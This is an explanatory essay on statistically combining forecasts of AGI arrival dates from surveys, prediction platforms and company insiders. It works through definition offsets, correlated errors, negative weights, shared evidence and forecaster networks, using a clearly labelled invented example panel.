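A supra-Bayesian chooses one definition of AGI and gives each source that uses another definition an *offset*, the expected difference in log-years between when the source's definition is met and when the chosen one is. If a platform's criteria are likely to be met in 80% of the time it takes to meet the chosen definition, the offset is the natural logarithm of 0.8, or about −0.22. Subtracting this from the logarithm of the platform's median changes a median of 7 years to 8.75 years.

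The best evidence about offsets comes from a single group of people forecasting two targets, because the gap then can't come from a difference between groups. *Forecasting AGI* found an even chance of AGI before 2028 on Manifold and before mid-2030 on Metaculus. Both the criteria and the traders contribute to that gap, and the two dates aren't enough to separate their effects. The AI Impacts surveys are more useful because they asked about both the full automation of labour and machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues give 2164 as the 2022 survey's median for full automation, 104 years later than its median for the other milestone. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years, but the ratio barely changed. Full automation was 3.7 times as far away as the other milestone in the first survey and 3.9 times in the second, an offset of about 1.3 log-years both times. Two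 surveys from one series are weak evidence, but they suggest that an offset on the log scale can hold steady while all the dates move.

Offsets are uncertain, and that uncertainty should be included in the error variance. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years. Moving a median of 24 years later by that amount is a shift of 0.35 to 0.5 log-years, so a standard deviation of 0.4 seems reasonable for a typical offset. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a source with an error standard deviation of 0.8 and an offset uncertain by 0.4 has a total standard deviation of 0.89, a small increase.

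In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question about what share of the panel would judge AI progress to have been "rapid" by 2030. The published paper had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording. Part of titotal's argument applies to any forecast of a panel's verdict, including LEAP's majority vote. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't. That expert should give a 36% chance of the panel choosing "rapid", well above the 23% for rapid progress itself. The institute's defence was that a vote gives researchers something they can score, which is fair, but a reader who wants a forecast of AGI itself has to correct for this difference.

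For AGI, the more likely problem is delay, because a panel may take time to agree that it has arrived. If agreement takes two years, a panel will recognize AGI that is 22 years away in 24 years, an offset of only 0.09 on the log scale. If AGI is two and a half years away, the panel will recognize it in four and a half years, an offset of 0.59. A fixed delay therefore needs a different offset for each possible arrival date, so it is cleaner to subtract the delay in calendar years before taking logarithms.

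The research group Epoch AI averaged a set of timelines without adjusting for their differing definitions, and warned readers to be cautious for that reason. An offset is better than a warning, but it doesn't make every forecast comparable. If a forecast could refer to either of two milestones as far apart as the two in the AI Impacts surveys, the offset could be uncertain by 1.3 log-years. That would nearly quadruple the source's variance, and its forecast would hardly affect the result. A reader who can't estimate even roughly how far apart two milestones are, or who thinks one could happen without the other ever following, should leave the source out and report it separately. A Turing-test market is one such source when the question is about the automation of work.

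### Bias and reported spread

Written out in log-years, a source's central forecast $m_i$ has four parts:

$$m_i = \theta + d_i + b_i + e_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the true time to arrival, $d_i$ the offset for the source's definition, $b_i$ its bias about its own target and $e_i$ the remaining error. A source that typically forecasts half the true wait has a bias of −0.69, and correcting for it turns a forecast of 3 years into one of 6. Uncertainty about the bias widens the corrected forecast, as uncertainty about the offset does. If the bias estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecast's standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

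Offset and bias enter the arithmetic in the same way, so it is easy to correct for the same thing twice. If a platform's dates run early because its criteria are easy, a forecast already adjusted for those criteria should not also be adjusted for the platform's optimism, unless there is separate evidence of optimism. The track records of surveys, platforms and insiders give some indication of which groups forecast too late, but they come from questions much smaller in scope than AGI.

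The variance of $e_i$ is harder to set, because sources publish several numbers that resemble it. Murphy and colleagues report three ranges for one LEAP question, the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The typical expert's quartiles were 9% and 28%. The experts' central estimates had quartiles of 9% and 30%, which measures how much they disagreed. Pooling every expert's distribution gave quartiles of 7.3% and 34.6%. Across all the panel's questions of this type, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement among them for 51%.

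The LEAP range of 2039 to 2065 appears to reflect the typical expert's own uncertainty, because the panel normally reports the median of its experts' quartiles. If the AGI answers split in the usual proportions on the log scale, the pooled distribution would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 log-years instead of 0.8. Murphy and colleagues caution that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts and can give a badly calibrated result even when each forecaster is well calibrated.

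The error variance measures how far the group's central forecast tends to land from the truth once the bias is removed, and none of these ranges measures that. Two hundred experts could agree closely and all be wrong by a factor of three, or disagree widely around an accurate median. A large sample reduces the uncertainty that comes from which experts happened to answer, but it doesn't reduce any error they share. If 200 experts' medians have a standard deviation of 0.8 log-years, this sampling uncertainty in the group median is only about 0.07 log-years.

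If a source is calibrated in the sense used earlier, its stated spread matches its error variance. If it is overconfident, its track record shows how much to widen the spread. For example, if the truth falls between a source's quartiles only 30% of the time instead of half, and its errors are normal and unbiased, their standard deviation is 1.75 times the stated value, so a stated 0.8 should become 1.4. Without such a record for AGI, the reader has to choose a widening factor and try others.

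### The example panel

The rest of the calculation uses three invented sources, loosely modelled on real ones: a survey of researchers, a forecasting platform and a group of company insiders. We assume the reader has already corrected their medians for definition and bias, and that all three use the same definition of AGI, count years from 6 December 2026 and are conditional on arrival before 2100. Each median has an error standard deviation of 0.8 log-years, which includes any doubt about the corrections.

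| Invented source | Median wait | Median date | Log-years | Two-thirds range if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20 years | December 2046 | 3.00 | 9 to 45 years |
| Platform | 7 years | December 2033 | 1.95 | 3 to 16 years |
| Insiders | 2.5 years | June 2029 | 0.92 | 1 to 6 years |

The last column assumes a flat prior in log-years. The medians resemble published figures, but the 0.8 is a round number chosen for convenience. It happens to match the LEAP experts' stated spread, but nobody has measured it as an error. Using the same value for all three sources makes the arithmetic easier to follow, because any difference in their weights then comes from the correlations between their errors.

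## The normal model: how correlation sets the combined median and spread

The three sources in the example panel are equally reliable and forecast waits of 20, 7 and 2.5 years. To combine these into one arrival distribution, a reader needs a joint likelihood for all three forecasts. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, supplied one simple enough to work out by hand. It gives each pair of sources its own error correlation, and Winkler found that the combined distribution depends heavily on how strongly the errors are correlated. In the example panel, changing the correlations moves the median by more than a year and the late end of the range by nine years.

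### Deriving the formula

Let $x_i$ be source $i$'s median in log-years, after the corrections for definition and bias, and $\theta$ the true value. The source's error is $x_i-\theta$. Winkler's model assumes that the errors average zero, that they are jointly normal (so any weighted sum of them is normal too), and that the reader knows their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For three sources:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_1^2 & \rho_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2 & \rho_{13}\sigma_1\sigma_3\\ \rho_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2 & \sigma_2^2 & \rho_{23}\sigma_2\sigma_3\\ \rho_{13}\sigma_1\sigma_3 & \rho_{23}\sigma_2\sigma_3 & \sigma_3^2\end{pmatrix}$$

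The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each source's error. Each off-diagonal entry is the *covariance* between two sources' errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, give two reasons for using the normal distribution. First, many things contribute to a forecast's error, and errors with many small causes tend to be roughly normal. Second, the distribution is a natural way to represent experts who share information. The first reason is weaker for AGI than for the economic forecasts they studied, because an AGI forecast may depend mostly on one question, such as whether today's methods can lead to AGI.

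Under these assumptions, the likelihood of the forecasts is:

$$L(x\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(x-\theta\mathbf 1)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\theta\mathbf 1)\right)$$

$x$ is the column of forecasts and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so $x-\theta\mathbf 1$ lists the errors the sources would have made if the true value were $\theta$. The prime turns a column into a row, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$. The product is a single number that measures how implausible those errors are. With one source, it is the squared error divided by the variance.

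With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. Multiplying out the product gives

$$\theta^2\,(\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)\;-\;2\theta\,(\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}x)\;+\;\text{terms without }\theta$$

which is a quadratic in $\theta$, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Its mean is the value of $\theta$ that makes the quadratic smallest, and its variance is one divided by the number multiplying $\theta^2$:

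$$\hat\theta=\frac{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}x}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},\qquad V=\frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

Converting $\hat\theta$ back from log-years gives the combined median, and the square root of $V$ is the combined spread, still in log-years. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) uses the same two expressions as a benchmark for a decision-maker who sees every expert's original forecast.

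The mean is a weighted average of the forecasts, with weights that add up to one. Economists arrived at the same weights in the 1960s without Bayes' theorem, by looking for the weighted average with the smallest error variance. For two sources, the first source's weight and the combined variance are:

$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2},\qquad V=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

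If the two standard deviations are equal, each source gets half the weight whatever the correlation, and the combined variance is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. The platform alone gives a median of 7 years and a standard deviation of 0.8. Combining it with only the insiders, at a correlation of 0.8, lowers the standard deviation just to 0.76 but moves the median to 4.2 years. The median moves this far because the reader has no reason to trust the platform more than the insiders, so the best estimate is halfway between them.

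### The panel with and without correlation

Suppose first that all three sources in the panel have independent errors. Each gets a weight of one third, and the combined median is the cube root of 20 × 7 × 2.5, or 7.0 years. The standard deviation is 0.8 divided by the square root of three, or 0.46 log-years. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so dividing and multiplying the median by 2.1 gives a range of 3.3 to 15 years.

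Now suppose the reader thinks that platform users and insiders react to the same news and rely on the same extrapolations, and gives their errors a correlation of 0.8. The survey's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each of the others. These correlations are as invented as the panel itself. With the survey first, the matrix is:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.192&0.192\\0.192&0.64&0.512\\0.192&0.512&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

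Finding the weights means finding three numbers that $\Sigma$ turns into a column of ones, and then rescaling them to add up to one. The platform and the insiders are interchangeable in this matrix, so they share the same number, $b$. Let $a$ be the survey's. After dividing $\Sigma$ by 0.64, the equations are:

$$a+0.6b=1,\qquad 0.3a+1.8b=1$$

The solution is $a=0.741$ and $b=0.432$. Since $a+2b=1.605$, the weights are 0.46 for the survey and 0.27 for each of the other two forecasts. The combined variance is 0.64 divided by 1.605, or 0.40, and the standard deviation is 0.63. The weighted average of the three forecasts is 2.15 log-years, which corresponds to a median of 8.6 years.

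The table adds a case in which every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Error correlations | Weights (survey, platform, insiders) | Median | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 7.0 years | 0.46 | 3.3 to 15 years |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 7.0 years | 0.65 | 2.4 to 21 years |
| 0.8 for platform and insiders, 0.3 for the other pairs | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | 8.6 years | 0.63 | 3.0 to 24 years |

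Between the first row and the last, correlation moves the early end of the interval by only a few months, because the later median offsets most of the extra width. Nearly all the change is at the late end. The chance that AGI takes more than 15 years rises from 5% under independence to 19% under the unequal correlations in the last row. Magnus and Vasnev (2023) warn more generally in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* that ignoring positive correlation can make the band around a combined forecast much too narrow.

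### An error common to every source

In the second row of the table the spread is wider than under independence, but the median hasn't moved. This is an instance of a general result. Suppose each source's error has two independent parts, a common error $c$ that is the same for everyone and a part $u_i$ that isn't:

$$x_i=\theta+c+u_i$$

Take any weighted average of the forecasts, with weights that add up to one. Its error is

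$$\sum_i w_i(c+u_i)=c+\sum_i w_iu_i$$

The common error enters the combined error in full, whatever the weights are. If its variance is $\gamma^2$ and the covariance matrix of the other parts is $\tilde\Sigma$, the variance of the combined error is $\gamma^2+w'\tilde\Sigma w$. The weights affect only the second term, so the weights that minimize the total are the same as they would be without the common error. Under a flat prior, the common error therefore adds $\gamma^2$ to the combined variance without changing the weights or the median.

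Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proves this and explains that $c$ can be read as the effect of events that none of the forecasters could have foreseen. A war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips would make nearly every AGI forecast too early, even if each had been a sensible reading of the evidence. Forecasters can therefore err in the same direction without copying each other.

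The result also explains the last row of the table. Every cell of that matrix includes 0.192, so we can treat it as the variance of a common error and subtract it. This leaves each source with a variance of 0.448, and the platform and the insiders with a covariance of 0.32. The average of the platform and the insiders then has a variance of (0.448 + 0.32)/2 = 0.384, less than the survey's 0.448, so the pair gets a weight of 0.54 and the survey gets 0.46. Combining them gives a variance of 0.207, and adding back the common 0.192 gives 0.40 again.

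The median moves because the errors of the platform and the insiders are more correlated with each other than with those of the survey. A reader who worries that the whole field is wrong about AGI, but can't say in which direction, should widen the interval and leave the median where it is. A reader who suspects an error in a particular direction should treat it as a bias and correct the individual forecasts for it.

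Elliott also found that a large common error makes the choice of weights matter less for accuracy. In one simulation, three forecasts had best weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the common error was about as large as the best forecaster's own error, a simple average had a mean squared error 26% higher than the weighted combination. When Elliott tripled the standard deviation of the common error, the gap fell to 2%, although the estimated weights hardly changed. The panel gives a similar result. With the unequal correlations, equal weights would give a standard deviation of 0.64 instead of 0.63. The two medians are 7.0 and 8.6 years, but under the model they should be almost equally accurate.

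### Adding the reader's prior

With a prior that isn't flat, common error affects the median as well. If the prior is normal in log-years with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the posterior mean is:

$$\frac{\mu_0/\tau^2+\hat\theta/V}{1/\tau^2+1/V}$$

The prior acts as one more source, with errors independent of the others'. It gets more weight when the forecasts are less precise as a group.

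Suppose the reader's prior has a median of 15 years and a standard deviation of 1 log-year, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 5.5 and 41 years. If the panel's errors are independent, the prior gets 18% of the weight and the median moves from 7.0 to 8.0 years. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the prior gets 30% and the median is 8.8 years. The forecasts and their weights relative to one another are the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to common error.

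With the unequal correlations, the median is 10.1 years, about two years later than under independence. Most of the difference comes from the survey's larger weight. If the prior had kept its 18% share, the median would have been 9.5 years. Raising that share to 29% adds the remaining seven months.

The pull toward the prior gets stronger as the common error grows. Suppose each source's independent error has a standard deviation of 0.8 log-years and the common error has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the whole panel could easily be wrong by a factor of four. The combined median is then 12 years, and the prior has 71% of the weight. Giving the prior that much weight is reasonable when the forecasters could all be badly wrong together, provided the reader's prior isn't subject to the same mistake.

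If the sources started from the same prior as the reader, the calculation counts that prior more than once, as it did with the three forecasts of 40%. The model assumes that a source's errors average zero whatever the true date is, but a forecaster still partly relying on a prior of 20 years will tend to be too late if AGI comes soon and too early if it comes much later. The example panel does not correct for this, but anyone using real forecasts has to recover the signals first or accept some double counting.

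### Negative weights

The formula can give a source a weight below zero. Drop the insiders, and suppose the platform is more accurate than the survey, with an error standard deviation of 0.6 against 1.0. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.48, and the platform's weight is:

$$\frac{1.0-0.48}{0.36+1.0-0.96}=1.3$$

The platform forecasts 7 years and the survey 20, but the combined median is 5.1 years, earlier than both, because the survey's weight is −0.3. The next table shows how this happens as the correlation rises.

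| Correlation | Platform's weight | Survey's weight | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 9.2 years | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 7.6 years | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 7.0 years | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 5.1 years | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 3.6 years | 0.49 |

In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain why a negative weight can be right. The less accurate source gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.6 here. Above that threshold, the two sources tend to err in the same direction, and the survey tends to err by more. So when the survey's date is later than the platform's, both are most likely too late, and the gap between them helps us estimate how far to correct the platform. Here the gap is 1.05 log-years, and the best guess is that the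 platform is too late by 0.3 of that, or 0.31 log-years, which lowers its forecast from 7 years to 5.1.

A correlation of exactly 0.6 is what you would get if the survey's respondents copied the platform and added some random noise of their own. Radchenko and colleagues point out that such a source deserves no weight, since it adds no information to the platform's forecast. To justify a negative weight, the reader has to believe that the survey exaggerates the platform's errors, so that when the platform's error is 0.3 log-years, the survey's is on average more than 0.3 in the same direction.

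This could be true of AGI forecasts. If researchers and platform users both underrate how fast AI is improving, and the researchers follow the news less closely, the researchers might underrate it more. But a common error that affects both sources equally can never produce a negative weight by itself, because it adds the same amount to the covariance as to each variance. The weight turns negative only when the covariance is larger than the smaller variance, as 0.48 is larger than 0.36. A reader could easily assume this by accident, choosing standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 because one source seems better and a correlation of 0.8 because they share a lot of evidence, without noticing that the three numbers together imply exaggeration.

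Many people still find the result hard to accept. If a survey's forecast is 20 years and a platform's is 7, a combined median of 5.1 looks like a mistake. It looks even stranger that if the survey's forecast rises to 30 years, the combined median falls to 4.5. Clemen and Winkler acknowledged that some decision-makers would find a result outside the range of the forecasts unreasonable, and they tested a version that moves any such result to the nearest forecast.

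Their data give sceptics some support. They combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four economic models whose errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. In one extreme case, with $\Sigma$ estimated from only five past errors per model, the forecasts ran from 3.3% to 8.5% and the weights from −2.4 to 3.4. The combined forecast was −9.0%, but actual growth was 6.8%. Poor estimates of $\Sigma$ can produce errors like this even if the formula is right. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9, a difference that nobody could detect for AGI forecasters, lowers the median by a year and a half and narrows the combined spread.

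One response is to forbid negative weights. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) show in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that this amounts to shrinking the covariances the reader had assumed. In the example, the rule gives the platform all the weight, as if the covariance were 0.36 and the correlation 0.6. This seems a sensible default for AGI timelines. A reader who wants to go outside the range of the forecasts should have a specific reason to think one source exaggerates another's errors.

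### Disagreement doesn't widen the result

The formula for $V$ contains $\Sigma$ but not the forecasts, so once the reader has fixed $\Sigma$, the combined spread is the same however much the sources disagree.

Suppose two experts forecast 2 and 10, each with an error variance of 1. The two-source formula gives a posterior mean of 6 and a variance of $(1+\rho)/2$. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.71, so the reader is almost certain that the truth is between 4 and 8, a range that both experts considered unlikely. Two experts who had both said 6 would have produced the same posterior. Positive correlation widens the posterior a little, but even at $\rho=1$ the standard deviation is only 1, and highly correlated experts should rarely disagree by that much.

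The example panel has a mild version of the same problem. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.8, three sources will disagree by at least as much as the panel does about 18% of the time, which is unremarkable. With the unequal correlations, the figure is 3%, mainly because of the correlation of 0.8 between the platform and the insiders. Sources that share so much of their error should typically differ by a factor of 1.7 or less, but these two forecasts, 7 years and 2.5 years, differ by a factor of 2.8. One panel isn't enough to estimate the correlation, but this much disagreement suggests that the correlation may be lower than 0.8 or that all the errors may be larger than the reader assumed. Raising every standard deviation to 1.2 increases the 3% to 21%. The median stays at 8.6 years, but the 90% interval widens from 3.0–24 years to 1.8–41 years.

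The model doesn't make this adjustment, so the reader has to check for it. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, proposed replacing the normal distribution with *t*-distributions. These are also bell-shaped but have heavier tails, so a very large error is rare instead of practically impossible. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls the tails, and lower values make them heavier. A *t*-distribution can arise when the error is normal but the reader is unsure of its variance.

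If the experts at 2 and 10 instead have independent errors that follow t-distributions with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the posterior has two peaks, at about 2.5 and 9.5. Each peak is three times as high as the density at the midpoint, 6. The posterior's standard deviation is about 3.2. If both experts had said 6, there would be one peak and a standard deviation of 0.76. Disagreement now widens the posterior because the reader takes it as a sign that one of the experts has made a very large error, but can't tell which.

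A combined distribution with two peaks seems closer to how many people think about AGI than one with a single peak. If insiders expect AGI within a few years and a survey puts it decades away, a reader may well believe that one group has misunderstood the situation, and find a date halfway between the two less likely than either. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.8 log-years, however, two independent sources produce two peaks only if one forecasts a wait about 25 times as long as the other. The survey and the insiders in the example panel differ by a factor of eight, so combining them this way still gives a single peak. The most extreme published forecasts come closer to the 25-fold difference, with the shortest from company leaders at about one year and the LEAP experts' median at 24 years.

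## Shared evidence, and forecasters who read one another

The example panel produces wide ranges, and a reader who wants a narrower one might collect more forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much that helps when the sources' errors are correlated. In the simplest case, $n$ sources each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same error correlation $\rho$. With a flat prior, the best estimate is the plain average of the forecasts, and its variance is:

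$$V=\frac{\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the last term shrinks as the reader adds sources, so the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The table uses the panel's error standard deviation of 0.8 log-years and assumes the extra forecasts leave the median at 7.0 years.

| Number of sources | Standard deviation if independent | 90% interval | Standard deviation if $\rho=0.5$ | 90% interval |
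|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 3.3 to 15 years | 0.65 | 2.4 to 21 years |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4.6 to 11 years | 0.59 | 2.6 to 19 years |
| 100 | 0.08 | 6.2 to 8.0 years | 0.57 | 2.8 to 18 years |

The *equivalent number of independent sources* is $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more sources at the same correlation never raises that number above two.

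### What the next source adds

Adding a source with different errors helps much more than adding another of the same kind. In the table, seven extra sources with a correlation of 0.5 lower the standard deviation only from 0.65 to 0.59. A single extra source that is just as accurate, but whose errors are independent of the others', lowers it to 0.51. Even an independent source with an error standard deviation of 1.13, much less accurate than the rest, would help as much as adding an unlimited number of correlated sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a similar finding by the psychologist Robin Hogarth: adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding those with the best individual records.

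Studies of other kinds of forecast disagree about how many to collect. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that Hogarth recommended between 6 and 20 forecasters, while Libby and Blashfield found that the first two or three brought most of the improvement. Clemen and Guerard applied the equivalent-number idea to forecasts of US gross national product, using a simple extrapolation of past growth as the baseline. They found that one econometric forecast was worth obtaining for the current quarter, but a second didn't seem to be. For more distant quarters, the econometric forecasts added little to the extrapolation.

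The formula for the equivalent number assumes equally accurate sources with equal correlations. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) gives an exact number in some cases and only upper and lower bounds in others.

### Why separate reasoning isn't enough

Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random noise. Their model helps explain why forecasters who reason separately can still have highly correlated errors.

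Suppose two AGI forecasters both look at benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. One gives benchmarks two thirds of the weight and revenue one third, and the other does the reverse. Assume both pieces of evidence are unbiased and equally accurate guides to the arrival date, and the forecasters add no noise of their own. If the errors in the two pieces of evidence are independent, the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, even though they disagree about which evidence matters more. If the errors in the evidence have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one impressive but misleading product raises both scores and sales, the correlation between the forecasters' errors rises to 0.93. In that second case, it would still be 0.5 if one forecaster looked only at benchmarks and the other only at revenue.

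In the model, correlation between experts rises when the pieces of evidence are more correlated, when there are more of them, and when the experts weight them more similarly. It falls when the experts' judgements are noisier. A low correlation is therefore not always a good sign, since it may just reflect careless forecasting.

### Counting public evidence once

When forecasters share some evidence and have some of their own, averaging their forecasts counts the shared part too heavily. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine opinions that depend on one another for this reason. A simple case shows the problem. Let $s$ be a public signal about the arrival date that everyone sees, and let each of $n$ forecasters also have a private signal $p_i$. All the signals have independent errors with variance 1. Each forecaster sensibly reports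 the average of the two signals they have:

$$x_i=\frac{s+p_i}{2}$$

Each report has an error variance of 1/2, and each pair of reports has a covariance of 1/4, so their error correlation is 0.5. If the reader averages the reports, the variance is

$$\frac14+\frac{1}{4n}$$

whereas someone who had all $n+1$ signals could average them and get a variance of $1/(n+1)$. With ten forecasters, those figures are 0.275 and 0.091. The average of the reports always gives half the weight to the public signal. With ten forecasters it is only one of eleven equally good signals, so it should get 9%.

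The loss disappears if the reader can also see the public signal. For two forecasters the best estimate is:

$$\frac{2x_1+2x_2-s}{3}=\frac{s+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

Both reports include the public signal, so combining them counts it twice, and the negative weight removes the extra copy. This weight doesn't mean that the public signal is misleading or that anyone has exaggerated anyone else's errors. With $n$ forecasters there are $n-1$ extra copies, and the estimate becomes $[2\sum x_i-(n-1)s]/(n+1)$.

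This can move the median a long way. Suppose a well-known trend line puts AGI 4 years away, and two forecasters each give equal weight to the trend line and their own private signal and arrive at 8 years. On the log scale, 8 is halfway between 4 and 16, so each private signal must have been 16 years. Averaging the three signals on that scale gives 10 years, later than any date the reader was given. The correction barely changes the spread, which falls from 0.61 to 0.58 log-years.

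The correction requires knowing how much weight the forecasters gave the public signal. If they had given the trend line only a quarter of the weight, their private signals would have pointed to about 10 years, and the correct combined estimate would be 7.4 years. A reader who assumed equal weights would still get 10. Few AGI forecasters could say how much of their date came from any particular graph, so a reader should try several weights before trusting the correction.

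Often the reader can't see the shared evidence at all. Zeckhauser (1971), in an earlier *Combining Overlapping Information*, gives the example of doctoral examiners who share some impressions of a candidate but can't easily work out which. In Zeckhauser's numerical case, two investigators take samples of 30 and 40 observations and know that 10 are in both, but not which 10. Treating the samples as separate would give 70 observations. There are 60 distinct ones, but the two averages together are worth only about 54.5 because nobody can identify the duplicates.

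Zeckhauser weights each investigator in proportion to the number of observations that only that investigator has. The first has 20 such observations and the second has 30, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If all 30 of the first investigator's observations were also in the second's sample, the first would get no weight. An AGI forecast based on a lot of evidence may therefore deserve little weight if another forecast is based on all of that evidence and more.

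Better shared evidence can make the average forecast more accurate even as it makes forecasters' errors more correlated. Suppose the public signal becomes four times as precise, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. Forecasters who weight their signals correctly now give it 80% of the weight, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Yet the variance of the average of ten reports falls from 0.275 to 0.164. Correlation limits how much extra forecasters can add, but a reader who treated low correlation as a sign of quality would choose the less accurate set of forecasts here.

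### When forecasters read one another

AGI forecasters also read other people's forecasts. Someone entering a date on a platform may have just seen its current median, and a researcher answering a survey may have read a famous scenario the week before. Fernandes models how this affects a combined forecast.

In the model, $n$ experts start with unbiased forecasts whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$. Experts who are neighbours in a network see each other's forecasts. In a single round of communication, each expert averages their own forecast with their neighbours' original forecasts. The decision-maker then averages the revised forecasts without knowing that the experts have talked.

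Suppose the three sources in the example panel made their forecasts before reading one another's. Those forecasts average 7.0 years. If one group then exchanges forecasts with both of the others, the average moves toward that group's forecast. The three revised forecasts average 5.9 years if that group is the insiders, and 8.4 years if it is the survey's researchers.

Forecasters reading one another adds no bias in Fernandes's model because the expert in the middle is as likely to be too early as too late. That assumption seems doubtful for AGI. If people pay more attention to dramatic forecasts, and dramatic forecasts tend to be too early, reading one another will make the average forecast too early.

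Even without bias, communication usually makes the average less accurate. Its variance becomes:

$$\sigma^2\,[\rho+(1-\rho)\,Q]$$

Fernandes calculates $Q$ by counting two-step paths through the network, and it also equals the sum of the squared weights of the experts' *original* forecasts in the final average. Without communication, each original forecast has a weight of $1/n$, so $Q=1/n$ and the formula reduces to Clemen and Winkler's. $Q$ is larger when the weights are unequal.

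The weights are very unequal in a *star*, where one expert is connected to everyone and the others are connected only to that expert. With ten experts, the central expert's original forecast ends up with 46% of the weight and each of the others with 6%. $Q$ is 0.244, compared with 0.1 if nobody had communicated. In a very large star, the central expert's weight approaches one half and $Q$ approaches one quarter. The central forecast has in effect become a public signal, which also kept half the weight in the earlier example.

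Fernandes proves that no other sparse connected network has a higher limiting $Q$ as the group grows, where "sparse" means that there are only just enough links to join everybody. The damage is greatest when the experts had a lot of independent information to lose:

| Original error correlation | Extra variance in a star of 10 | Extra variance in a star of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 24% |
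| 0.8 | 4% | 6% |

Adding experts can even make a star's average worse. $Q$ is lowest with 15 experts, and after that the growing influence of the central expert slightly outweighs the extra information. The loss is smaller if the experts follow several different people, or if the followers are also linked to one another. Splitting a large group into $K$ equal stars reduces $Q$ to about $1/(4K)$, so two equally popular AGI forecasters with separate audiences add half as much to this part of the variance as one forecaster whom everyone follows.

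The other extreme is a *regular* network, in which everyone sees the same number of forecasts. Every original forecast then keeps a weight of $1/n$, and communication doesn't make the aggregate less accurate. This holds whether the experts sit in a ring and see only two neighbours each or all see one another. Fernandes concludes that unequal attention matters more than the amount of communication.

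If all the experts see one another's forecasts, they report the same number and their errors have a correlation of 1. The equivalent-number formula correctly counts them as one source, but that source contains everyone's information. A reader who gave it the error variance of one expert working alone would make the combined spread too wide. So the variance and the correlation in $\Sigma$ have to describe the same forecasts, either those made before sharing or those made after.

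Fernandes's star is more favorable than the typical case for AGI, because its central expert reads all the followers and a famous forecaster usually doesn't. If the central expert ignores the other nine, $Q$ rises from 0.244 to 0.325. But the model allows only one round of communication, and longer discussion can recover information lost in the first. Bacharach studied people who share a prior, each make one observation and repeatedly reveal parts of their revised beliefs. If everyone correctly accounts for how the others reached their beliefs, they converge on a consensus that contains all the private information, at least for the normal distributions in the model. That accounting is difficult, and someone who moves their AGI date toward a platform's median on every visit isn't doing it, because they don't work out which part of the median is new.

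### A famous forecast and a shared dataset

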